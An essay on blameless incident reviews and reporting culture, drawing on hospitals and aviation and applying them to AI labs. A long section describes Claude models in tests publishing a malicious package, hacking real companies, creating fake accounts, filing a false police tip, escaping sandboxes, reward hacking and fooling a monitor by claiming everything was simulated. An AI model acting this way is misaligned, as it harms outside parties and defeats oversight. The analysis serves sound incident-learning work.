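*Learning from Failure at Etsy*, an influential 2012 post on Kitchen Soap by John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, argues that removing blame helps a company learn. Allspaw describes a cycle that starts when an engineer contributes to an outage and the company punishes or shames them. Other engineers then stop telling managers the details of their work. Managers know less about how people really do their jobs, so they miss the conditions that will cause the next outage. Etsy instead asks the engineer for a detailed account of what they did,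 saw, expected and assumed, and promises not to punish them for it. Allspaw thinks this still holds engineers accountable, because Etsy expects them to help fix the problem and teach others to avoid it.

Google argues that a company can't "fix" people but can fix the systems they work with. Its postmortems assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on what they knew. Google also publicly rewards candor. At a company-wide meeting in 2014, an engineer described how his release had taken down a critical service for four minutes. Colleagues had given him two small bonuses for reversing it quickly, and an audience of thousands applauded. The response might have been less generous after a longer outage. Google credits its postmortem culture with reducing outages, but gives no figures.

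Reviewers can understand why a decision made sense to someone and still think it was unacceptable. Allspaw reasons that an engineer's action must have made sense to them at the time, or they would not have taken it. But this is also true of someone who understands a danger and decides to risk it. Allspaw quotes the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, who wrote that accidents don't happen because people gamble and lose. Yet one explanation Hollnagel offers instead, that the person thought the result was worth the risk, describes a gamble.

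### Where just culture draws the line

In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist Reason (1997) rejects a complete amnesty for unsafe acts. Workers usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and they lose faith in a system that lets those people carry on. Reckless workers also endanger their colleagues. Reason recommends a just culture, which holds people to account for reckless or deliberate violations but does not punish honest errors. He estimates from experience that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, so he and supporters of blameless reviews would treat most cases alike.

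Reason recommends a substitution test, devised by Neil Johnston, for deciding whether someone deserves blame. Reviewers ask whether a different person with similar training and experience would probably have behaved differently in the same situation. If not, blame serves no purpose. Hindsight bias can easily distort the answer, so a lab should ask engineers who do not know how the event ended.

Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, distinguishes four kinds of conduct, which can overlap. The examples in the table are invented.

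| Conduct | Meaning | Example at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | Inadvertently doing the wrong thing | An engineer leaves a password in a file by accident |
| Negligence | Failing to notice a risk one should have noticed | An engineer assumes a sandbox is isolated and does not check |
| Knowing violation | Breaking a rule on purpose, perhaps without seeing any danger | An engineer skips a required check because everyone on the team does |
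| Recklessness | Consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk | An engineer turns off the last working monitor and signs the safety form in a colleague's name |

Marx, an aircraft engineer who became a lawyer, thinks discipline should depend on the risk a person knowingly took. He criticizes a Texas hospital that gave nurses points for medication errors and could dismiss a nurse who had more than 55. The hospital added 5 points if the patient was unharmed and 70 if the patient died. Because of this outcome bias, an intoxicated nurse whose patient was unharmed might have ended up with 10 to 20 points, while a conscientious nurse whose patient died would have had 80 or 90.

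Punishing every knowing violation is also a mistake, according to Marx. One US airline found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation, mostly because workers had developed shortcuts without realizing the danger. Workers who expect punishment for a shortcut will claim to have followed the procedure, so managers cannot find out about the habits that lead to the normalization of deviance.

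Negligence is the hardest case. The threat of punishment may make people more careful before they act, but it can't deter someone from taking a risk they haven't noticed. Punishing them also discourages others from reporting their own mistakes. Marx favors letting negligent workers come forward safely. A lab has another reason to agree with him, because its logs can show what an engineer did but seldom why. It should publish its rule on what it will punish before an incident, when nobody knows whom the rule will protect.

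### What researchers found in hospitals

*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) studied eight units at two teaching hospitals. Edmondson expected better-led units to make fewer drug errors. For six months, medical investigators looked for errors by reading patients' charts, visiting the units daily and collecting confidential reports. Staff separately rated their unit and its nurse manager.

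The investigators found between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days, with more errors in the units with better ratings. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the manager's coaching was 0.74. Edmondson concluded that staff in the better-rated units were probably more willing to report errors. A researcher who had not seen the error rates observed each unit and ranked them by openness. With one exception, his ranking closely matched the error rates. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

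Edmondson also separated the errors by how they were found. For errors known only from voluntary reports, the correlation with coaching was 0.79. For errors that investigators also found in patients' charts, it was 0.31, which could easily be due to chance. One would expect this pattern if the better-rated units reported more errors without making more. But with only eight units, the difference between the two correlations could also be due to chance. Edmondson acknowledges that she could not separate the errors staff made from the errors people detected, so the study does not show that open units are safer.

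Later research has linked psychological safety more strongly to learning than to performance. In a meta-analysis, teams with more psychological safety reported more learning behavior (a correlation of 0.52) and shared more information (0.50), but the correlation with task performance was only 0.29. In studies of individuals, the correlation with performance was 0.40 when people rated the performance and 0.07 when researchers measured it objectively. Studies of teams did not show that gap. These are all correlations, and a team may feel safe partly because it is doing well.

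Candor also does not guarantee good analysis. Researchers who watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals found that the nurses met an obstacle, such as missing supplies, about once an hour. In 93 percent of cases, the nurses worked around the problem without telling anyone who might have removed its cause. Fear of blame was probably not the main reason, since the nurses usually had not caused the problems. They had little spare time and thought coping alone was part of the job. An engineer at an AI lab who restarts a crashed test and moves on may also be leaving the cause in place.

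### How pilots trade reports for limited immunity

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit high ground on its approach to Washington, killing 92 people. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots. According to Christensen (2007), in *Learning from Incidents*, the crash led to the first US reporting system for such events, the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It started in 1976. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them, rather than to the FAA, which can.

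Under terms that the FAA published in 1985, it could still find that a pilot had broken a rule, but it would not fine the pilot or suspend their license if four conditions held:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot could prove that they had sent NASA a report within ten days.

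The immunity helps a pilot only if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, so a pilot who thinks a controller noticed the mistake has a strong reason to file a report. NASA's staff call the pilot, remove identifying details and destroy the original report. Reason reports that the system received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 30,000 in 1995. By then, NASA had sent out about 1,700 alerts and notices about hazards.

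The main drawback is that the immunity excludes deliberate violations. A lab that copied these terms might not hear from a team that always skips a check, even if it would hear from an engineer who forgot one. Marx draws the line at recklessness, which would protect both the team and the engineer.

Denmark went further in 2001, when its parliament made reporting compulsory for pilots and air traffic controllers but barred the authorities from prosecuting anyone on the basis of their own report. Breaching the confidentiality of a report is an offense, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*. Denmark described the results in a 2003 paper for ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, titled *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation*. Reports of events during flights rose by more than 75 percent. In 2002 the authority also received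 about 870 reports on air traffic control, covering a type of event that people had not reported before.

Some of the rise in flight reports may have been a recovery from an earlier fall. In 1997 Denmark's freedom of information law forced the authority to reveal what was in its reports, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level. If it was still that low in 2001, a rise of 75 percent would have brought it to only 88 percent of the 1996 level. The law that granted immunity also made reporting compulsory, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from immunity.

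Still, reports fell when confidentiality ended and rose after it returned, which is better evidence than a rise alone. Dekker and Laursen describe the same pattern in general terms, saying that reports increase greatly when a system becomes confidential and drop sharply when court cases threaten to expose the people who filed them. But at least part of their evidence for the increases comes from Denmark itself.

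Immunity may not be enough if nothing happens after people report. In a study of hospital surveys summarized by PSNet, organizational learning and feedback about errors were the factors most strongly associated with how frequent staff perceived reporting to be.

### What a rise in reports means

The number of reports depends on both how many events occur and how many of them people report:

reports = events × share reported

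Suppose reports at a lab double from 20 a month to 40. The table shows three possible explanations.

| | Events | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| More danger | 200 | 20% | 40 |
| More candor | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| More candor and less danger | 80 | 50% | 40 |

A manager who sees only the last column cannot tell whether to worry, and one who rewards teams for having few reports may be rewarding them for not reporting problems.

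A lab can use a second, independent count to distinguish how often events happen from how willing staff are to report them. British Airways did something similar by scanning its flight data recorders for unusual events, while keeping the crews' names from managers. An AI lab could have auditors search the month's logs without seeing the staff's reports. Suppose staff report 40 events and the auditors find 25, including 10 that staff also reported. This suggests that staff report 10 out of every 25 events, or 40 percent, so the month probably had about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 events.

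With so few events, the true total could be anywhere from about 65 to 190. The method also assumes that staff and auditors notice events independently of each other. If both tend to notice the obvious ones, the real total is higher than the estimate. Even so, a lab that repeated the audit every few months could see whether its staff were becoming more or less willing to report.

It also helps to look at how serious the reports are. Reason notes that safety reports at British Airways more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the two highest risk categories fell by two thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. A manager would hope to see this pattern if staff were reporting more openly and danger was falling, although the airline graded the risks itself.

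### Whether accidents fall

Reason describes a Swedish study in which a new incident reporting scheme led workers to suggest more improvements but did not significantly reduce accidents. In a follow-up that also trained workers to recognize incidents, the severity of injuries fell by 56 percent, but accidents were as frequent as before. Most of these accidents involved individual workers, so the result may not apply to failures of a whole system.

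Denmark has a more encouraging example. Reports there showed that private pilots were entering runways without permission, and the authority began a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Christensen's figures show 23 of these entries in 2002 and 52 in 2003, then 31, 18 and 9 over the next three years. The jump in 2003 may have come from pilots who had learned from the campaign what to report. The later fall probably reflects, at least in part, fewer unauthorized entries rather than less reporting, because the total number of aviation reports held steady at about 3,700 a year. But most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout, and a year with an unusually high count is often followed by lower ones.

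Safety can also improve without more reporting. According to FlightGlobal, an independent study for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, found that air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Eurocontrol blamed the poor reporting on a lack of legal protection in most European states. However, the study gave weight to compliance with safety requirements, which doesn't necessarily mean fewer accidents.

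### How lawyers limit what a company writes down

Even if a company promises not to punish its engineers, a court may still read their postmortems. US law protects confidential communications with lawyers made to seek or give legal advice, and documents prepared for a lawsuit, but an ordinary postmortem usually qualifies for neither protection. Companies therefore often have a lawyer hire and direct the investigators after a cyberattack.

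*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. It reports that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted the investigators' contact with the client's staff and kept their conclusions from most of the client's employees. Some lawyers wanted no written report.

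The lawyers had reason to worry. In 2020 a US court ordered the bank Capital One to turn over an investigator's report on a data breach to people who were suing the bank. The court reasoned that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without a lawsuit, and the bank had shared the report with dozens of employees. Google's advice to circulate postmortems widely, though good for learning, is therefore legally risky.

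AI companies now face the same conflict. US states have sent OpenAI a subpoena and preservation requests, which can stop the company from deleting records but can't make anyone write candid new ones. A cautious lawyer might advise staff to discuss the May and June warnings only in person.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI did this, and its August report was unusually detailed for a company facing legal action. But the report did not explain why on-call staff let the June 27 run continue. A blameless postmortem would omit the staff's names but include their reasons, because other engineers need to learn from them. OpenAI may have left the reasons out because of legal caution, or because it had not finished reviewing how its staff responded.

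Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods propose protecting investigators' work whether or not a lawyer directs it, while requiring companies to disclose specific evidence about the attack. US aviation law is similar. The National Transportation Safety Board publishes its accident reports, but nobody can use them as evidence in a suit for damages. In suits against most other companies, plaintiffs generally can't use a later repair to prove negligence, but courts often let them use the written analysis that led to the repair.

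### The case for keeping liability

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm to other people. Suppose a safeguard costs a lab $2 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a serious intrusion by 10 percentage points. An intrusion would cost the lab $5 million and outsiders $50 million. The safeguard saves the lab an average of $500,000 a year, so a lab that considers only its own losses will not buy it. If the lab also has to pay for the outsiders' losses, the expected saving rises to $5.5 million a year, and the safeguard is worth buying.

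This works only if victims can find out who harmed them. If they could trace only a quarter of the harm to the lab, the lab's expected saving would fall to $1.75 million, and it would again have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Liability therefore encourages both prevention and concealment, and works better alongside a legal duty to report.

Lawsuits can also produce useful information. In the 1980s American anesthesiologists, who faced high malpractice premiums, began studying insurers' files on closed claims. They found that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented many injuries, and the profession adopted monitoring standards in the same period. But in 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of medical malpractice and found that most showed no significant link between a higher risk of liability and better care. Insurance may be part of the reason,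 since it pays most of the cost of a doctor's mistake.

Marx separates compensating victims from punishing the people who made the mistake. In New Zealand, a public scheme compensates patients for medical injuries, and the criminal law deals with reckless staff. A similar approach for AI could make a lab pay for the damage its agents cause, whether or not anyone was careless. The lab would still have a reason to prevent harm, and an engineer's admission of a mistake would matter less in court because the payment would not depend on fault. But the lab might still try to hide that its agents caused the damage.

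A company can also be held liable and still review its staff's actions without blame. It can pay for the damage without punishing an engineer who made an honest mistake.

### Whether staff at AI labs can speak up

Hospitals have tried for decades to get employees to report errors and have not solved the problem. *Psychological safety and error reporting within Veterans Health Administration hospitals* (Derickson, Fishman and Osatuke, 2015) found that a substantial minority of employees would not report an error.

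Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and the documents allowed it to cancel shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never canceled anyone's shares, and it released most former employees from the agreements after journalists reported on them. Current staff could also have taken the terms as a warning.

The OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki may have distrusted the company's own channels, or used them and been dissatisfied with the result. OpenAI has not published how many reports its new internal process for safety issues has produced or what happened to them.

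*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose. California's SB 53, which followed later that year, bars frontier developers from retaliating against employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Requiring updates is sensible, given the hospital evidence on feedback.

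The law gives much less protection to staff who report near misses. An engineer who saw agents leaving notes for one another in late May would have struggled to show a danger on the scale that the law defines as catastrophic. An engineer whose job did not include managing such risks would not have qualified for this protection. For most events that could teach a lab something, staff still depend on their employer's promise not to punish them.

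A lab could test whether its staff believe that promise by staging harmless anomalies, such as an unexplained message on a test server, and counting how many people report them. It should publish the results only for whole departments, because using them to discipline individuals would confirm the staff's fear of blame.

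## How Anthropic traced its incidents and tested its fixes

A lab needs candid staff to learn why people made their choices, but it can study a model's behavior without relying on anyone's memory. It usually has a full transcript of what the model did and wrote, and it can run the same model again from any point in it. Anthropic did this with the incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Its work is some of the best public evidence on whether an AI company can find an incident's causes and show that a fix works.

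### How OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for tests in which Claude had reached the internet when it should not have been able to, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By July 24 it had identified three incidents. On July 27 it tried to contact the three organizations whose systems Claude had entered, and the two it reached had not noticed anything.

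The search covered 141,006 test runs. Six of them, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in, the earliest in April. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. The exercises ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a contractor. Anthropic stated in its instructions that the model had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

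Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to do the searching, and the agent overlooked the transcripts that held the fourth incident, from January. The four incidents were:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs. In one of them it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
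- An internal research model lost its target when the test software shut the machine down after 24 hours. It scanned about 9,000 addresses, broke into a company's system, realized that the company was real and stopped.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but a fault in the test software blocked the command, and it broke into an outside machine.

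Anthropic later searched 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2 percent) that had them. The scan found the same four incidents again and no others as severe. Because those incidents were already known, finding them is weak evidence that the scan would catch unfamiliar ones. A lab could measure this by planting, say, 100 invented incidents among its transcripts and counting how many the scan finds.

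Anthropic had evidence of the January break-in for about six months, but nobody looked for it until another company described a similar event. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Since labs run similar tests, when one reports an incident, the others should search their own records for similar ones.

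### What a lab can do with a recorded run

Accident investigators can put other pilots in a simulator and see how they handle the same emergency. They cannot send the original pilot back to the minute before the crash with no memory of it. A lab can do almost exactly that with a model. In its September assessment, Anthropic used several methods:

- Researchers resampled the models, which means running a model again from a chosen point in a transcript, many times, to see how often it acts the same way.
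- They edited the evidence before a rerun, for example by making a system look more obviously real, to see whether the model's behavior changed.
- They paused a transcript and asked the model what it thought was going on.
- They rebuilt the situation as a new simulated test and put other models through it.
- They ran monitors over the old transcripts to see what the monitors would have caught.

A model restarted at its 67th action has no record of what happened next, so hindsight cannot affect the rerun. Its answers to questions are less trustworthy than its behavior in a rerun. When researchers asked Mythos 5 an ordinary question, 13 percent of its answers included an admission that its actions might do real harm, compared with 27 percent when they described the question as private.

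### Why Anthropic changed its diagnosis

Anthropic first diagnosed an operational failure because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them.

To test this, researchers reran Mythos 5 from just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. Yet it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns, with or without the added evidence. It reliably gave up its original plan only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22 percent of reruns.

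Mythos 5 could also recognize the evidence. Researchers showed each result from the run, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real, whereas the model had clearly interpreted about 1 percent that way during the original run. Asking the question so directly may explain part of the gap, but the model had described 72 percent of the results as simulated during the run, so it was not ignoring the issue.

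Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When researchers added a registration record showing that the business was years old, the model still engaged with the company's site in 67 percent of reruns, compared with 69 percent without it. A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23 percent, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. The two incidents looked alike in July, but this model needed a clear rule about permission rather than more evidence that the company was real.

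The incident at the UK's AISI also counts against the first diagnosis, because the model's internet access there was deliberate. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and, according to AISI (2026), created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt that test in simulation. They found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

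In September, Anthropic revised its view and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. The first diagnosis took a week and conveniently placed most of the fault in a network setting, though there is no sign that Anthropic chose it for that reason. A lab can lower the risk of a premature diagnosis by publishing the facts quickly and leaving the causes open until it has rerun the events.

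The revised diagnosis requires a different fix. Closing the network would have prevented all four incidents, but it would not help when a model needs internet access for its work.

### How close the research model came to doing more harm

In July Anthropic cited the research model's behavior as a reason for cautious optimism, though it warned against reading much into isolated cases. The model was the newest of the three and the only one that stopped after recognizing that its target was real. Researchers later restarted it from the point where it had recognized the company and let it take up to ten more actions. It backed off in only 5.5 percent of the reruns. The original ending depended heavily on luck, and treating it as a sign of progress was outcome bias.

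If the model had the same 5.5 percent chance of stopping in every block of ten actions, it would have a 57 percent chance of still attacking 100 actions later (0.945 to the tenth power). But its choices may be linked, so that a run that does not stop early never stops. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth, and longer reruns would help settle it.

Resampling can measure how close a near miss came to causing harm. In the invented case of the agent whose stolen password had expired, a lab could edit the transcript so that the login succeeds, simulate the second machine and run the agent 100 times. If the agent deletes the appointment records in 60 of those runs, the expired password probably prevented a serious incident. If it withdraws in 99, the lab has a much smaller problem. The result also refines the earlier estimate of risk, which assumed that every escape did harm:

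expected harmful events per week = crossings per week × chance that the safeguard fails × chance that the agent then does harm = 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.018

That is about one harmful event a year.

Researchers also found an easy fix during the reruns. They gave the research model a command for ending the task, without penalty, if its environment had failed. The model used it every time, within four turns of losing its target. Opus 4.6 had tried to quit in January but could not. Labs should build a working exit into every test and check it before each run.

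### Why no single root cause emerged

Anthropic also searched its training records for what had taught Mythos 5 to explain away evidence. It found mild versions of the habit, such as arguing that a shortcut was technically within the rules, in roughly 2 to 4 percent of training episodes. If training had been rewarding the habit, one would expect the rate to rise during training, but it did not. In about 0.025 percent of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated. The websites were in fact simulated, and some of the tasks were broken and had no proper solution. Anthropic suggests that training so much in simulations may have made its models too quick to assume they are in one.

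The most informative evidence comes from an experiment with a few training environments in which the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's safety tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. Later, Anthropic went back to a checkpoint midway through training and trained a copy with a broader set of these environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

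Anthropic now calls leaving the environments out a mistake. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the copy trained on more environments than Anthropic had originally removed. The decision also looks less careless given what staff knew at the time, since they had weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. But the difference between the two versions' safety results was within normal variation, which made the comparison inconclusive, and Anthropic treated that as good enough.

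Reward hacking may have contributed too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. It also carried out a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack in 38 percent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models ever did. This shows that rewarding cheating can produce such behavior, but it doesn't show that this happened in Mythos 5.

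### Warnings from training that Anthropic acted on

Anthropic had been worried about reward hacking for months when it noticed in February that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic threw away three days of training, changed the environments and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. This was a strong response because, unlike OpenAI's server repair in July, it removed what the model had learned.

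By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its thinking. In April, it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged over 10 percent of the environments for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and allowed each one back only after it was fixed and passed a new review.

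Automated monitors flagged some flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in training. Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It could also have a second reviewer judge a random sample of dismissed flags without seeing the first verdict. If 30 of 200 sampled flags turned out to be real problems, the lab could estimate that about 15 percent of dismissals were wrong.

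The lessons also did not reach every team. In the same months, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. But by its own account, this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Outbound connections therefore stayed open in that part of its work. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

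### How newer models and monitors performed

Anthropic rebuilt the hacking exercise as a simulation to test whether later models had improved. Models could solve it only by going outside the permitted targets. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software or deceiving a person. In a second set of tests, it gave models coding tasks they could finish only by breaking out of a sandbox. The table lists some of the models, from older to newer.

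| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking test | Attempted sandbox escape in the coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking test, but only about as well as the older Opus models, so Mythos 5 looks like an outlier. The improvement in the coding tests is more convincing. The measured rates of bad behavior are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke it.

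The newest models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment, even though one could argue that the models would have behaved well in a real situation. That is sensible, because Mythos 5 also justified its actions by claiming the situation was simulated when it was acting on the real internet.

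Good behavior in a simulation is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. Researchers could investigate this by making the same test more realistic in stages. If newer models behave well only because they recognize a test, their behavior should get worse as the test becomes more realistic.

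The monitors had mixed results. The ones Anthropic built after the incidents caught the behavior reliably, but that was an easy test. The filters on its public models would have blocked the first three incidents, but testers cannot use them because they also block legitimate hacking exercises. A third safeguard, which checks each action in Anthropic's coding product, would have denied 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions but only 7 percent of the research model's, perhaps because the research model's attack so closely resembled an ordinary exercise.

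The most worrying result came from a monitor that checks transcripts afterwards for sabotage and unusually reckless acts. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions, so it would probably have missed the worst of the incidents. The model had written that everything was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When researchers removed the model's reasoning and kept only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. But the same monitor caught the research model only because that model had written about the harm it caused. A lab could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have a person review any case where the results differ.

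### What the October disclosures showed

Anthropic made several changes after the July incidents and asked its outside testers to adopt them too. The table grades four of them on the hospital scale.

| Change | Strength | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Run hacking tests without internet access by default, and verify this beforehand | Strong | Would have closed the route the models took in all four incidents |
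| End a run automatically if a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet | Strong | Catches the known incidents on replay |
| Confirm that each task can be solved | Medium | Two of the four break-ins came after a model lost its target |
| State the limits in the prompt as instructions | Weak | Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns right after a reminder, but in 40% when the reminder was three turns old |

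On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed more cases, which the company considered much less severe. Claude models had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying it recalled someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. They found it in their records, marked as spam. The police called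 the delay in detecting and reporting the tip, which they put at two months, "unacceptable".

The tip shows what the fixes left out, but not that they failed, because it came before them. Most of the fixes concerned hacking tests in sealed sandboxes, while this task needed live websites. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms. Any list of forbidden actions will leave something out, which is one reason to class written limits as a weak action. Anthropic was lucky, because the last safeguard was a spam filter it had neither built nor tested.

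Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behavior. It is also changing its training, because most of the cases followed a pattern it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. Anthropic had described a very similar tendency in August. It first secured the kind of test where the behavior had appeared, and only later secured the other tests where it could appear.

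A better test of the fixes would be whether new incidents become rarer. Outsiders could judge this only if Anthropic published when each case occurred and how many runs it had checked.

### What replay cannot explain

Researchers cannot connect a rerun to the real internet, so another model has to simulate the replies from outside systems, and the original model may respond to these differently than it would to real ones. Mythos 5 also tended to continue whatever it had begun, so a rerun that starts late in an attack, with the model's earlier actions already in its context, may make the model look worse than one that starts at the beginning.

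Results are even harder to interpret when a newer model continues from an older model's transcript. Opus 5 declined to go further in every rerun from Mythos 5's transcript, but in almost none from the research model's. A lab that had tested only Mythos 5's transcript would have thought the problem was solved. AI graders scored most of these experiments, and Anthropic trusts the comparisons between conditions more than the exact percentages.

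Replay also cannot explain why neither company checked the connection or why nobody noticed the January break-in for months. Anthropic's July report attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding and lists checks that both companies could have made, but it does not explain how the misunderstanding arose. Investigators can learn that only from messages, documents and interviews.

### Choosing among tens of thousands of cases

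Axios reported on September 26 that AI labs were investigating tens of thousands of cases. If each case took as much work as a hospital investigation, 20,000 cases would occupy 200 to 900 people for a year.

Software can do much of the sorting. Many cases will be nearly identical, like the four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, and a lab needs to study only one from each group closely. The lab could then rerun each remaining case 20 times from the key moment to estimate how often it would have ended in harm. An agent that stopped just short of a real system, but goes ahead in most reruns, deserves attention before one that did something minor and rarely repeats it.

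The sorting software should not rely on the model's own explanation, or it might file a case like the PyPI attack under permitted exercises. Technical severity alone is also a poor guide. The false murder tip required no hacking, but it could have wasted detectives' time or misled a grieving family. Cases that affect people outside the lab should therefore get higher priority, and the lab should tell those people before it finishes its analysis. Anthropic contacted the three hacked organizations within four days of starting its search, which is a reasonable standard.

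People should also check a random sample of the cases that the software sets aside. If they review 300 and find nothing serious, the lab can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 1 percent of the set-aside cases are serious. That could still be 200 cases out of 20,000, so a lab that must avoid missing even a few would need a much larger sample.

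## How to learn from research bets that failed

Nobody can rerun a research program the way Anthropic could restart its models just before a break-in and watch what they did next. If a lab gives up on a direction after two years, it can't find out what the same people would have achieved with another method, or whether another team would have made the first one work.

A failed research bet is also weaker evidence of a mistake than a safety failure is, because even good bets usually fail. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling*, a review of drug-testing methods, reports that about 10 percent of drugs entering human trials win approval and that developing a drug takes 10 to 15 years. AI researchers get results sooner, but a team may still finish only one or two large projects a year.

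### How much ten failures reveal

Suppose a research director backs ten independent directions, each with a 20 percent chance of working. All ten will fail about 11 percent of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). Among 20 directors with equally good judgment, about two would see all ten fail.

Suppose a second director also believes that her directions each have a 20 percent chance of success, but the true figure is 10 percent. All ten will fail 35 percent of the time. Ten failures are therefore about three times as likely if a director is overconfident in this way, so they are only weak evidence that she is. A lab that had put the chance of such overconfidence at one in five should raise it to about 45 percent after ten failures.

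If a successful bet returns ten times its cost, the lab doubles its money on average under the first director and only breaks even under the second.

The director learns even less from ten failures if the bets share an assumption. Suppose the assumption has a 20 percent chance of being true, and all ten directions work if it is true and fail if it is false. Then there is an 80 percent chance that all ten will fail, the same as if the director had made only one of the bets.

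### Scoring written forecasts

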